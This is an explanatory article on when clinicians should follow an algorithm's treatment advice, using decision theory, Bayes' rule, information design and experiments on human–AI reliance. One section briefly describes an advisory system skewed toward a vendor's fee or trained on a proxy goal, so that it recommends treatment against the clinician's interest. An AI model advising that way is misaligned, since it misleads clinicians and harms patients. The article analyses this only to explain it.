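# When to follow an algorithm's advice: trust, distrust and the design of the information behind it

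## A treatment decision with advice from an algorithm

An algorithm that advises a clinician takes in patient data, such as test results or a scan, and returns a risk score or a recommendation. The clinician makes the final decision, so the algorithm affects patients only through what the clinician does with its output. Clinicians may follow advice they should have disregarded, or ignore advice that would have prevented a mistake.

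Decision theory, the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, gives a rule for responding well to advice. Game theory extends it to cases where the adviser also has interests. Information design studies how someone chooses in advance what a decision-maker will see, knowing how that person will respond. Here the decision-maker is the clinician, and the designer is whoever decides what information the algorithm may use and display, such as a hospital or a software developer.

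The economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, reduce the problem to a single choice with these payoffs:

| | Patient needs treatment | Patient does not need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 1 | −1 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 |

In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) have in mind decisions like cardiac ablation, a procedure for irregular heartbeat that doctors now recommend based on age, the burden of the arrhythmia and a few other summary figures. "Needs treatment" means that the treatment would help. The zeros in the bottom row are the baseline from which the table measures gains and losses, so they don't mean that a sick patient left untreated suffers nothing.

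### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient needs treatment. Treating is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 on average, and not treating is worth 0. Treating is therefore better when p is above 1/2, the treatment threshold. At exactly 1/2 the two actions are equally good.

Benefit and harm are seldom equal in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a general rule derived by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, B how much treatment helps a patient who has it, and H how much treatment harms one who doesn't. Treating is the better choice when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, so the threshold for p is H/(H + B). When B and H both equal 1, the threshold is again 1/2.

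A large benefit lowers the threshold for treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, which means judging the benefit of advanced surgery for a malignant tumour to be nine times as large as its harm for a benign one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two competent surgeons who agree on the probability may still choose different operations.

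A clinician who has a probability but can't put numbers on the harms of each error can use the rule in reverse. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) consider a woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if under-treating her is at least about 16 times (0.94/0.06) as bad as over-treating her. The researchers think it isn't, and would wait rather than prescribe them.

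The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for conditions such as recurrent blood clots, where the event that defines the disease is also the event the treatment should prevent. Applying the classic threshold in such cases counts the same harm twice.

### From base rate to posterior

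The base rate is the share of patients in a group who need the treatment, as known before any advice. In a group of 1,000 patients with a base rate of 30% and no other information, p is 0.3 for each patient. The clinician should then treat nobody, for a total payoff of 0. Treating everyone would yield 300 − 700 = −400.

Now the clinician gets a signal, meaning anything whose value varies with the truth about the case. Here it is a recommendation to treat or not. Its sensitivity is the share of patients needing treatment for whom the algorithm recommends it, say 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of the other patients for whom the algorithm also recommends it, say 20%. In patient counts:

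| | Need treatment | Do not need it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm recommends treatment | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Algorithm recommends no treatment | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 patients with a recommendation to treat, 240 need treatment, or about 63%. This is the posterior, the probability that a patient needs treatment once the clinician has taken the signal into account. After a recommendation not to treat, the posterior is 60/620, or about 10%. Treating is the better choice only when the posterior is above the threshold of 1/2, so the clinician does best to follow the advice in both cases, for a total payoff of 240 − 140 = 100.

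This is Bayes' rule. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the posterior probability after a recommendation to treat is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f). Nixon and colleagues give a bedside version that multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which here is s/f = 4. Odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, which is again 63%.

A sensitivity of 80% means that the algorithm flags 80% of the patients who need treatment. This is easy to misread as an 80% chance that a flagged patient needs treatment. Nobody knows the patient's true state at the time of the decision, so the clinician needs the posterior, which is the probability that the patient needs treatment given what the clinician can see, such as the flag.

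The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average back to 30%. The average posterior equals the prior for any signal because, as Liang (2022) explains in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a person who expected new information to raise their estimate should have raised it already.

The same arithmetic applies to real patients in the ADNEX data. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model labelled 578 women high risk, 414 of them correctly, and 316 low risk, of whom 20 had a malignancy. The probability of malignancy is therefore 72% after a "high risk" label and 6% after a "low risk" one. A surgeon whose own threshold is 10% will act on the label. A surgeon whose threshold is 5%, and who sees only the label, should choose advanced surgery either way, because even the 6% risk is above that threshold.

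Many algorithms give a probability instead of a yes or no. These probabilities are calibrated if about 20% of patients given a probability of 20% turn out to need treatment, and likewise for every other value. ADNEX was not calibrated in this group, where 23% more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

Calibration is separate from how well a score ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking of patients would not change, but a surgeon who took the numbers at face value would turn down even the women at highest risk. A surgeon who knew about the division could multiply by 100 to recover the original probabilities. Dughmi and Xu (2016) write in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a signal has no meaning beyond the posterior it induces.

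The clinician may also have private information, meaning information about the case that the algorithm lacks, such as a patient's remark that is missing from the record. If this information is independent of the algorithm's errors, the clinician multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio as well. Two clinicians with different private information can therefore be right to act differently on the same recommendation.

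### When one signal is more informative than another

Suppose a fault in the hospital's software randomly reverses one in four recommendations. The sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% and the false-positive rate rises from 20% to 35%. In the same group of 1,000 patients, the posterior is 44% after a recommendation to treat and 19% after a recommendation not to. The recommendations still carry information, since they change the probability. But both posteriors are below 1/2, so the clinician treats nobody and the gain of 100 disappears.

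Anyone who has the original recommendation could produce the blurred one by reversing it at random. A clinician can therefore do at least as well with the original as with the blurred copy, whatever the base rate and treatment threshold. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that the converse also holds. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that signal B is a noisy version of signal A exactly when every rational decision-maker, with any prior belief and any payoffs, likes A at least as well as B. Signal A is then more informative in Blackwell's sense.

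"At least as well" can mean no better. In Liang's example, the base rate is 1/2 and a test is right three times in four. Running the test a second time, independently, makes the signal more informative but doesn't improve the decision. If the two results agree, the clinician does what they would have done after the first. If the results disagree, the probability returns to 1/2, where either action is equally good. The second test could still help a clinician with a different threshold.

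Blackwell's ordering is demanding, as *Weighted Garbling* (2024) stresses, and it leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Which signal in such a pair is better depends on the decision. For example, suppose a cautious test has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 40%, and a strict one has 60% and 5%. At a base rate of 30% and equal stakes, following the cautious test yields 285 − 280 = 5 per 1,000 patients, and following the strict one yields 180 − 35 = 145. If the benefit of treatment is instead nine times the harm, the clinician would treat everyone without any test, for a payoff of 2,000. The cautious test raises that to 2,285 by sparing patients who almost certainly don't need treatment. The strict test adds nothing, because 15% of the patients it clears need treatment, which is above the 10% threshold for treating.

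### Trust as an action and trust as an attitude

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, as ordinary speech does. They define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because there is no alternative.

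In the treatment decision, trust and distrust refer to actions. The clinician trusts the advice by letting it change what they do, and distrusts it by acting as they would have without it. Fudenberg and Liang use "distrust" in this way, for treating everyone or no one in a group according to the base rate alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the recommendation, whatever they believe or feel.

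The two meanings also diverge in experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use advice from AI and argues that trust scores do not show whether people rely on it appropriately. In the literature it surveys, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. These definitions are easy to measure but too harsh as a standard for judging the person. In the example above, a clinician who follows every recommendation treats 140 patients who don't need treatment, which counts as 140 cases of over-reliance. Yet nothing the clinician could see distinguished those patients from the other 240, and ignoring the advice would have been worse. Here, over-reliance instead means following advice that the clinician should have ignored given what they knew, and under-reliance means ignoring advice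 that they should have followed given what they knew.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, and how operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Even when an algorithm is sound, how much to trust it depends on how common the need for treatment is. Suppose the same algorithm, which recommends treatment for 80% of patients who need it and 20% of those who don't, is used in a group of 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10%. Following its advice now means treating 80 patients who need treatment and 180 who don't, for a payoff of −100, while distrusting it would yield 0.

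Trust can also be a matter of degree. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models it as the precision that the decision-maker attributes to the advice, which determines how much weight the advice gets relative to their prior belief. Too much weight is especially harmful when the algorithm repeats what the clinician already knows. Suppose a clinician notices a sign that doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, raising the probability from 30% to 46%. If the algorithm then recommends treatment only because the same sign is in the record, the probability should stay at 46%. A clinician who mistakes the recommendation for new evidence doubles the odds again, arrives at 63%, and treats the patient.

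*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses this mistake and finds that trust magnifies the double counting when the algorithm is weak and redundant, but helps people use a strong algorithm. As a remedy, it proposes training algorithms to predict what people miss.

### Advisers with aims of their own

All of this assumes that the algorithm's error rates are fixed, but they may not be. A vendor might, for example, earn a fee for every treatment and control what the software recommends. If clinicians follow every recommendation, the vendor gains by having the software recommend treatment for everyone. But a recommendation that never varies carries no information, so clinicians do better to go back to relying on the base rate.

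An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the adviser and one for the decision-maker, in which neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. When the base rate is below the threshold, "always recommend treatment" and "ignore the recommendation" form an equilibrium. The vendor can't gain by changing a message the clinician ignores, and the clinician can't gain by following a recommendation that is always the same. "Recommend honestly" and "follow" are not an equilibrium, because the vendor would gain by recommending treatment to every patient if the clinician followed the advice.

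If the vendor must commit to a rule before the first patient arrives, and clinicians know the rule, they can rely on it to interpret each recommendation. Economists call communication without such a commitment cheap talk. Dughmi and Xu note that commitment can arise without a contract when an adviser deals with the same people for long enough to have a reputation to protect. The designer in Fudenberg and Liang's model also commits, by setting limits on the algorithm before learning whether its objective matches the designer's.

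An algorithm can diverge from that objective, without malice or consciousness, just because it was trained on a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Fudenberg and Liang distinguish this misalignment from ordinary prediction error. While better data help an algorithm that merely makes mistakes, they can also help a misaligned one pick out the wrong patients to treat.

A clinician advised by an honest algorithm therefore needs to know whether its advice is informative enough to act on. If the algorithm may not be honest, its past accuracy is not enough to decide this, and the clinician has to ask what the adviser stands to gain if the advice is followed. A hospital designing the system can choose what information the algorithm receives about each patient and what it reports to the clinician, so the hospital has to ask which signal leads to the best treatment decisions, given how clinicians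 will respond to it.

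## When an honest algorithm's advice is informative enough to follow

An algorithm is honest here if its error rates don't depend on what anyone stands to gain from the clinician's response, so an honest algorithm can still make many mistakes. Its advice is worth following when the posterior after "treat" is above the treatment threshold and the posterior after "do not treat" is below it. Otherwise the advice can't change what the clinician does, so it has no value.

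This follows because the base rate is an average of the two posteriors and so lies between them. If both posteriors are below the threshold, the base rate is too, and the clinician treats nobody with or without the advice. If both are above it, the clinician treats everyone either way.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for physicians, argues by the same reasoning that a doctor should order a test only if the result could move the probability of disease across the threshold. One of its examples is the exercise test for coronary artery disease, which is positive in about 70% of patients who have the disease and 15% of those who don't. A patient whose chest pain is typical of angina has a 90% chance of disease before the test. A positive result raises that to 98% and a negative one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%,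 so they would treat this patient whatever the result. For a patient who starts at 30%, the same test moves the probability to 67% or 13%, so a doctor with a threshold of 50% should act on the result.

### How many false positives are too many

Suppose the base rate is 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the stakes are equal, so that the threshold is 1/2. Without advice, the clinician treats nobody and gets a payoff of 0. A clinician who follows the advice gives needed treatment to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients and needless treatment to 0.8f of them, where f is the false-positive rate. Following the advice therefore yields 0.16 − 0.8f per patient.

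| False-positive rate | Posterior after "treat" | Posterior after "do not treat" | Payoff per patient from following | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Follow |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 | Either |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.04 | Ignore |

Following the algorithm is better than treating nobody only if its false-positive rate is below 0.20. At 0.20, it recommends as many needless treatments as needed ones. At 0.25, it still flags 80% of the patients who need treatment, and a recommendation to treat raises the probability that a patient needs treatment from 20% to 44%. But most of the patients it flags don't need treatment, so a clinician who followed it would do worse than one who treated nobody.

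Whether the clinician should follow the advice depends on the treatment as well as on the algorithm. If the benefit of treating were 1.5 times the harm, the threshold for treating would be 0.4. The posterior of 0.44 from the algorithm with the false-positive rate of 0.25 would then be high enough, and the clinician should follow that algorithm.

The condition has a general form. A recommendation to treat multiplies the odds by s/f, where s is the sensitivity, and a recommendation not to treat multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). With base rate b, benefit B and harm H, the posteriors fall on opposite sides of the threshold when

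(1 − s)/(1 − f) < (1 − b)/b × H/B < s/f.

The middle term is the strength of evidence a clinician needs before treating. It grows as the condition becomes rarer or the treatment more harmful, and in the example it is 4. The algorithm with a false-positive rate of 0.10 gives a ratio of 8, which is enough, but the one with a rate of 0.25 gives only 3.2.

Solving the same inequality for the base rate gives the range in which an algorithm is useful, which is 11% to 82% for the algorithm with a false-positive rate of 0.10. Below 11% the clinician should treat nobody, and above 82% everybody, whatever the algorithm recommends. Pauker and Kassirer derived these two limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and called them the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Their version includes the risks of the test, which narrow the range. If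 consulting the algorithm did harm equivalent to 0.02 per patient, it would be worth consulting only at base rates between 13% and 80%.

These calculations treat sensitivity and the false-positive rate as fixed, but many algorithms compute a score and recommend treatment when it passes a cut-off, which the designer can move. Suppose the designer sets a stricter cut-off for the algorithm with a false-positive rate of 0.25, lowering that rate to 0.05 and the sensitivity to 0.5. At a base rate of 0.2, the posterior after "treat" is now 71%, and following the advice yields 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 per patient. The score was therefore informative enough to follow, but the original cut-off was wrong for this decision. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that threshold models recommend too little testing when they overlook the choice of cut-off, because the best pair of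 sensitivity and false-positive rate changes with the pre-test probability.

### When the clinician knows something the algorithm does not

For the earlier algorithm with a false-positive rate of 0.10, a recommendation to treat multiplies the odds that a patient needs treatment by 8, from 1/4 (a base rate of 0.2) to 2. The clinician may also have a finding that the algorithm lacks, such as one that is four times as common in patients who don't need treatment as in those who do. The likelihood ratio of that finding is 1/4. If it is independent of the algorithm's errors, the odds fall from 2 to 1/2, a probability of 33%, and the clinician is right to override the recommendation.

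Overriding would be a mistake if the algorithm had already used the finding, because the clinician would then count it twice. If the algorithm reports a calibrated probability of 67% (odds of 2) that already accounts for the finding, the patient probably needs the treatment.

A bare recommendation doesn't show how strong the evidence was, but the conclusion is the same. If the algorithm weighs the finding correctly and recommends treatment only when the probability that the patient needs it is above the clinician's threshold, then more than half of the patients who have the finding and a recommendation to treat need treatment. The clinician therefore needs a reason other than the finding to override the recommendation.

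In radiology, which of the two cases applies often depends on whether the radiologist has only the image or also the rest of the patient's record. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists and an algorithm that used only the chest X-ray. In some conditions the radiologists also had the clinical history, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The history brought their assessments closer to those of a panel of five specialists, so it contained useful information that the algorithm lacked.

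In the researchers' example, an opacity on the X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia, but if the patient's history mentions no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely. A radiologist can reasonably adjust the algorithm's probability of pneumonia because there is no cough, but not because of the opacity, since the algorithm has already processed the same image.

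A finding that is absent from the algorithm's data can still be related to the algorithm's errors. For example, a symptom missing from the record may tend to occur in the same patients as an abnormality that the algorithm detects. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a check in which researchers measure the sensitivity and false-positive rate of one test separately in patients with a positive and a negative result on the other. If the rates are the same in both groups, the clinician can multiply the two tests' likelihood ratios. The primer warns that researchers seldom make this check, and advises caution with recommendations based on a sequence of tests.

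Private information can also make a weak algorithm useful. With the false-positive rate of 0.25, a recommendation to treat raises the odds only to 0.8, too low to act on. Suppose the clinician also has an independent finding that doubles the odds. The finding alone raises them from 1/4 to 1/2, which is also too low. Together, the recommendation and the finding raise the odds to 1.6, a probability of 62%, so the clinician should treat.

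*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an algorithm each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 1/2, a flag from just the doctor or just the algorithm isn't enough to justify it. Among a million people, treating those with both flags would reach 490 with the disease and about 100 without it.

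The condition for following the advice therefore applies to the probability after the clinician has taken their own findings into account. Advice has some value to a clinician if it could change what they do after at least one of the findings they might have. Amin and colleagues define an algorithm's marginal value as the best result achievable with both the algorithm's and the human's information, minus the best achievable with the human's information alone. They prove that the ratio of this marginal value to the algorithm's stand-alone value can be any number from zero upwards. An accurate reading of an X-ray may help a novice a lot but add almost nothing for an expert who has read the same X-ray. A hospital that buys the most accurate algorithm may therefore not get the one that helps its clinicians most.

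Amin and colleagues measure redundancy by modeling the human and the algorithm as combining small pieces of evidence, or cues, from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the algorithm's cues that the human already has. For a rational decision-maker, more overlap always lowers the marginal value of the algorithm. Overlap tends to stay the same as algorithms improve if they keep drawing on the same sources, because each improvement adds new and redundant cues in about the same proportion. A new kind of data, such as readings from a sensor that no clinician uses, can change the overlap.

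### When good and bad systems look alike

So far the clinician has known the algorithm's error rates. Suppose instead that half the systems on the market have a false-positive rate of 0.10 and half have a rate of 0.40, all with a sensitivity of 0.8, and that the clinician can't tell which kind the hospital has bought. For the clinician, this is equivalent to using a single system with a false-positive rate of 0.25. At a base rate of 0.2, the posterior after "treat" is 44%, so the clinician should ignore the advice, even when it comes from a system with the lower false-positive rate.

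Following a good system would gain 0.08 per patient and following a bad one would lose 0.16, for an average loss of 0.04 if half the systems are good. More than two-thirds would have to be good before a clinician should follow a system of unknown quality. Bad systems recommend treatment for 48% of patients and good ones for 24%, so a single recommendation to treat raises the chance that the system is bad from 1/2 to 2/3. If a reliable label identified the good systems, the clinician could follow those and ignore the rest, for an average gain of 0.04 per patient.

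A clinician who uses one system for long enough can do without the label. Over 100 patients, a good system would recommend treatment about 24 times and a bad one about 48 times, so the clinician could usually tell which one it is by counting recommendations, even without learning which patients needed treatment. This works only if the clinician knows the base rate.

Economists call this a market for lemons, after a 1970 paper by George Akerlof. "Lemon" is American slang for a defective car. When buyers can't recognise quality, they won't pay extra for it. Sellers of good products then leave the market, and the products that remain are worse on average.

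Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built such a market in an online experiment with 330 members of the public. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Participants earned 30 coins per correct answer and learned after each decision whether it had been right. The researchers replaced the ten systems after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

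Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A further group, with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty.

The case with six lemons comes closest to the pooling example. The researchers assumed that participants working alone would be right 55% of the time and earn 16.5 coins per decision. An unlabelled system picked at random is right 45% of the time and earns 3 coins less than that. Four of the six systems with a high accuracy label are good, so a system picked at random from the six is right 65% of the time and earns 3 coins more than working alone. Rational participants should therefore have delegated when the systems were labelled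 and worked alone otherwise.

The labels had no significant effect on how often participants delegated, however many of the systems were lemons. But participants with labels picked lemons much less often, and earned more as a result.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Share of decisions delegated, with and without labels combined | Extra coins per task with accuracy labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% | 36.4 |
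| 6 | 48% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 33% | 8.0 (not significant) |

Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted too little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and feedback hardly corrected these beliefs. With nine lemons and only accuracy labels, they should not have delegated at all, since three of the four systems with a high label were lemons. With full information, they should have delegated nearly every decision to the good system, but they delegated 57.7%, which cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what full delegation would have earned.

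Hidden quality was therefore harmful in the experiment, but participants didn't abandon the whole pool, as a rational decision-maker would. They also didn't rely fully on a good system when they were certain of its quality. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with the tasks and had to delegate a decision entirely or not at all, so the results don't carry over directly to a clinician who receives advice. Advice is also more flexible than delegation, because a person who receives a yes-or-no answer from a system known to be right only 15% of the time can do the opposite and be right 85% of the time.

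*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) also found that people's beliefs about a source's quality mainly affect whether they use it at all. Participants received identical advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from other people. They were more likely to change their answers when the label named the source that most of them thought was better at the task, which was AI for dating paintings and people for spotting sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the size of the change was similar for both sources.

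### Why free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker

Free advice can be worthless, but it can't make a rational clinician worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

The proof compares two clinicians. One must choose a single action now. The other will see a signal first and then choose. Whatever the signal turns out to be, the action that the first clinician chose is still available to the second, who will depart from it only if another action now has a higher expected payoff. The second clinician therefore does at least as well after every possible signal, and so at least as well on average. In symbols, where k is a signal, P(k) its probability, a an action and E(a | k) the expected payoff of that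 action after the signal:

Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ E(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × E(a | k).

The clinician picks the best action for each signal on the left side, and a single action for all signals on the right. When the false-positive rate is 0.10, the algorithm recommends treatment for 24% of patients, and treating each of them is worth 2 × 0.67 − 1 = 0.33 on average. The left side is therefore 0.24 × 0.33 = 0.08, and the right side is 0. When the rate is 0.25, both sides are 0 because not treating is best after either recommendation. The two sides are equal exactly when the same action is best after every signal, and then the advice can't change the decision.

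Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a racehorse that pays 1 or −1, the same payoffs as treating a patient. Before betting, the gambler can listen to a free tip. The tipster doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the gambler has some opinion about how reliable the tipster is. If the tip is too weak to change the bet, the gambler ignores it.

The guarantee concerns the average and not each case. Among 1,000 patients, a clinician who follows the algorithm with the false-positive rate of 0.10 harms 80 who would have been better off without the advice, and helps 160. It also depends on several assumptions about the problem and the person:

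- The advice costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, as well as money.
- Receiving the advice leaves the patient's condition, the available treatments and their payoffs unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, of the comedy duo Abbott and Costello, has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. In a hospital, this assumption fails if a clinician becomes liable for ignoring a recommendation once it is in the record.
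- The choice of treatment isn't itself evidence about the patient's condition. Skyrms shows that the theorem can fail in versions of decision theory that count such evidence in favour of an action.
- The clinician can tell exactly which signal they have received. Ahmed and Salow argue that this can fail when perception is imprecise, as with a glance at a clock that has no markings.
- The clinician will update by Bayes' rule, will then choose the best action, and knows this in advance.

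The assumption that clinicians update by Bayes' rule is the hardest for them to meet. They need to know the algorithm's error rates. Amin and colleagues point out that they also need to know when they and the algorithm tend to agree, and who is more likely to be right when they disagree. Clinicians rarely have this information, and if they lack it, the advice can leave them worse off than no advice.

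## How more informative advice can lead to worse decisions

The theorem that free advice can't hurt assumes a clinician whose other information is fixed, who weighs the advice correctly, and whose payoffs don't depend on what the algorithm recommended. Each assumption can fail in a hospital. A clinician may order fewer tests because of the advice, count it as independent evidence when it isn't, or fear the consequences of ignoring it. Honest, informative advice can then make treatment decisions worse.

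### Advice that replaces tests

A clinician who has seen a risk score can usually still order a test or read more of the patient's record before choosing a treatment. The advice therefore affects how much else the clinician finds out, whereas the theorem assumes that this amount is fixed. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational decision-maker who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The more the additional information reduces uncertainty on average, the more it costs to gather. The paper measures decision quality by the average payoff of the final action, without subtracting this cost.

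In the paper's main example, a treatment helps severe cases a lot and mild cases a little, but harms patients with a contraindication, a condition that makes the treatment dangerous.

| | Severe | Mild | Contraindicated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Payoff from treating | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Share treated without the algorithm | 86% | 44% | 1% |
| Share treated with the algorithm | 100% | 0% | 0% |

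Without the algorithm, the clinician tests patients before deciding. For every 1,000 patients, treating 86 severe cases gains 257, treating 133 mild cases gains 133, and treating about nine contraindicated patients by mistake loses 26. The total is 364, or 0.364 per patient. Subtracting the equivalent of 0.244 per patient for the tests leaves 0.120.

Now suppose an algorithm identifies every severe case without error. The clinician treats these 100 patients immediately, for a gain of 300. Of the other 900, a third are mild cases and two-thirds are contraindicated. A perfect test would gain an average of 0.33 per patient but cost 0.64, and weaker, cheaper tests aren't worth their cost either, so the clinician neither tests nor treats any of the 900. Decision quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300, or by 17.6%, because the chance of finding a severe case had justified tests that also found mild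 ones, and the clinician no longer runs those tests.

Whether this is harmful overall depends on how much the cost of testing matters. The clinician's payoff after costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300, and if the tests took up time that other patients needed, the saving could be worth more than the missed treatments. Chen and colleagues leave the cost out because the person who gathers the information often bears it privately, and others can't easily observe it. In the example, the cost is based on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They prove that advice never lowers the payoff after costs when costs are of this kind, but it can with some other measures of uncertainty.

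The example works only because there is a third kind of patient. Chen and colleagues prove that with only two states of the world, such as "needs treatment" and "does not", advice never lowers decision quality, whatever the actions and payoffs. To see why, suppose the clinician finds it worthwhile to keep testing until the probability that the patient needs treatment has either fallen to 20% or risen to 80%. In this model, those stopping points don't depend on where between them the clinician starts. Advice that leaves the probability between 20% and 80% therefore changes how much the clinician tests, but not the average quality of the decision. Advice that moves it outside that range leaves the clinician more certain than the tests would have. With three states, advice that rules out one of them can stop the clinician from telling the other two apart.

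*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) reached an earlier, more reassuring result. As Chen and colleagues describe it, machine input never lowers decision quality in its model, which has two states and two actions. But machine input often makes people think harder, according to ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023). Boyacı and colleagues find that even highly accurate input can do this when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure. The two-state theorem includes their result on quality as a special case. It also covers the basic treatment decision, where a patient either needs treatment or doesn't, but this protection against worse decisions can disappear once the clinician has to distinguish severe, mild and contraindicated cases.

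Advice can also redirect people's effort without ending it. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a clinician sorts patients into four categories. A correct answer is worth 30 in each of three serious categories and 5 in a routine one. Without advice, the clinician concentrates on telling the serious categories apart. When the algorithm indicates that a patient is probably routine, the clinician shifts towards the routine label and gathers less information about the serious ones. Decision quality falls by only about 0.6%, so the example establishes that a loss is possible but doesn't show that it matters much. The loss can't occur if all categories have equal stakes and the effort of gathering information follows Shannon entropy.

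In the treatment example, making the advice more informative first lowers decision quality and then raises it. At first, the system reports whether the case is severe for a random share of patients and reports nothing for the rest. As that share rises from none to all, quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the system then also reveals the exact state (severe, mild or contraindicated) for a growing share of patients, quality rises towards 0.600, the payoff from treating every severe and mild case and nobody else. Quality passes the original 0.364 once the exact state is revealed for about 21% of patients.

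Every step along the path makes the signal more informative in Blackwell's sense, because anyone with the later version could recreate the earlier one by discarding information. In the middle of the path, the advice is good enough that the clinician stops testing but too coarse to replace the tests. Chen and colleagues prove that such a path exists whenever some signal lowers decision quality. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower decision quality, because people then use it more and investigate less.

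### Counting shared evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. The clinician in the earlier example made this mistake by counting a sign in the patient's record twice. When clinicians do this, the assumption that they weigh the advice correctly no longer holds. Amin and colleagues work out when the mistake is serious enough to make advice harmful.

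In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has advanced, and the loss is the square of the error. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a more accurate source has a higher precision. Let m be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the clinician's own evidence, and a that of the algorithm's. The overlap λ is the share of the algorithm's evidence that the clinician already has. The expected loss is 1/(m + h) for the clinician alone and 1/(m + a) for the algorithm alone. For a clinician who uses the advice but neglects the overlap, it is

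1/T + 2λa/T², where T = m + h + a.

The first term is the loss if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for the overlap. Comparing this formula with 1/(m + h) shows that the advice helps only if

a > (m + h)(2λ − 1).

If less than half of the algorithm's evidence is redundant, the right side is negative and even a weak algorithm helps. If more than half is redundant, a weak algorithm does harm. For example, let m and h both be 1 and the overlap 0.67. The expected losses are then as follows:

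| Precision of the algorithm | Clinician alone | Algorithm alone | Clinician who neglects the overlap | Clinician who allows for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

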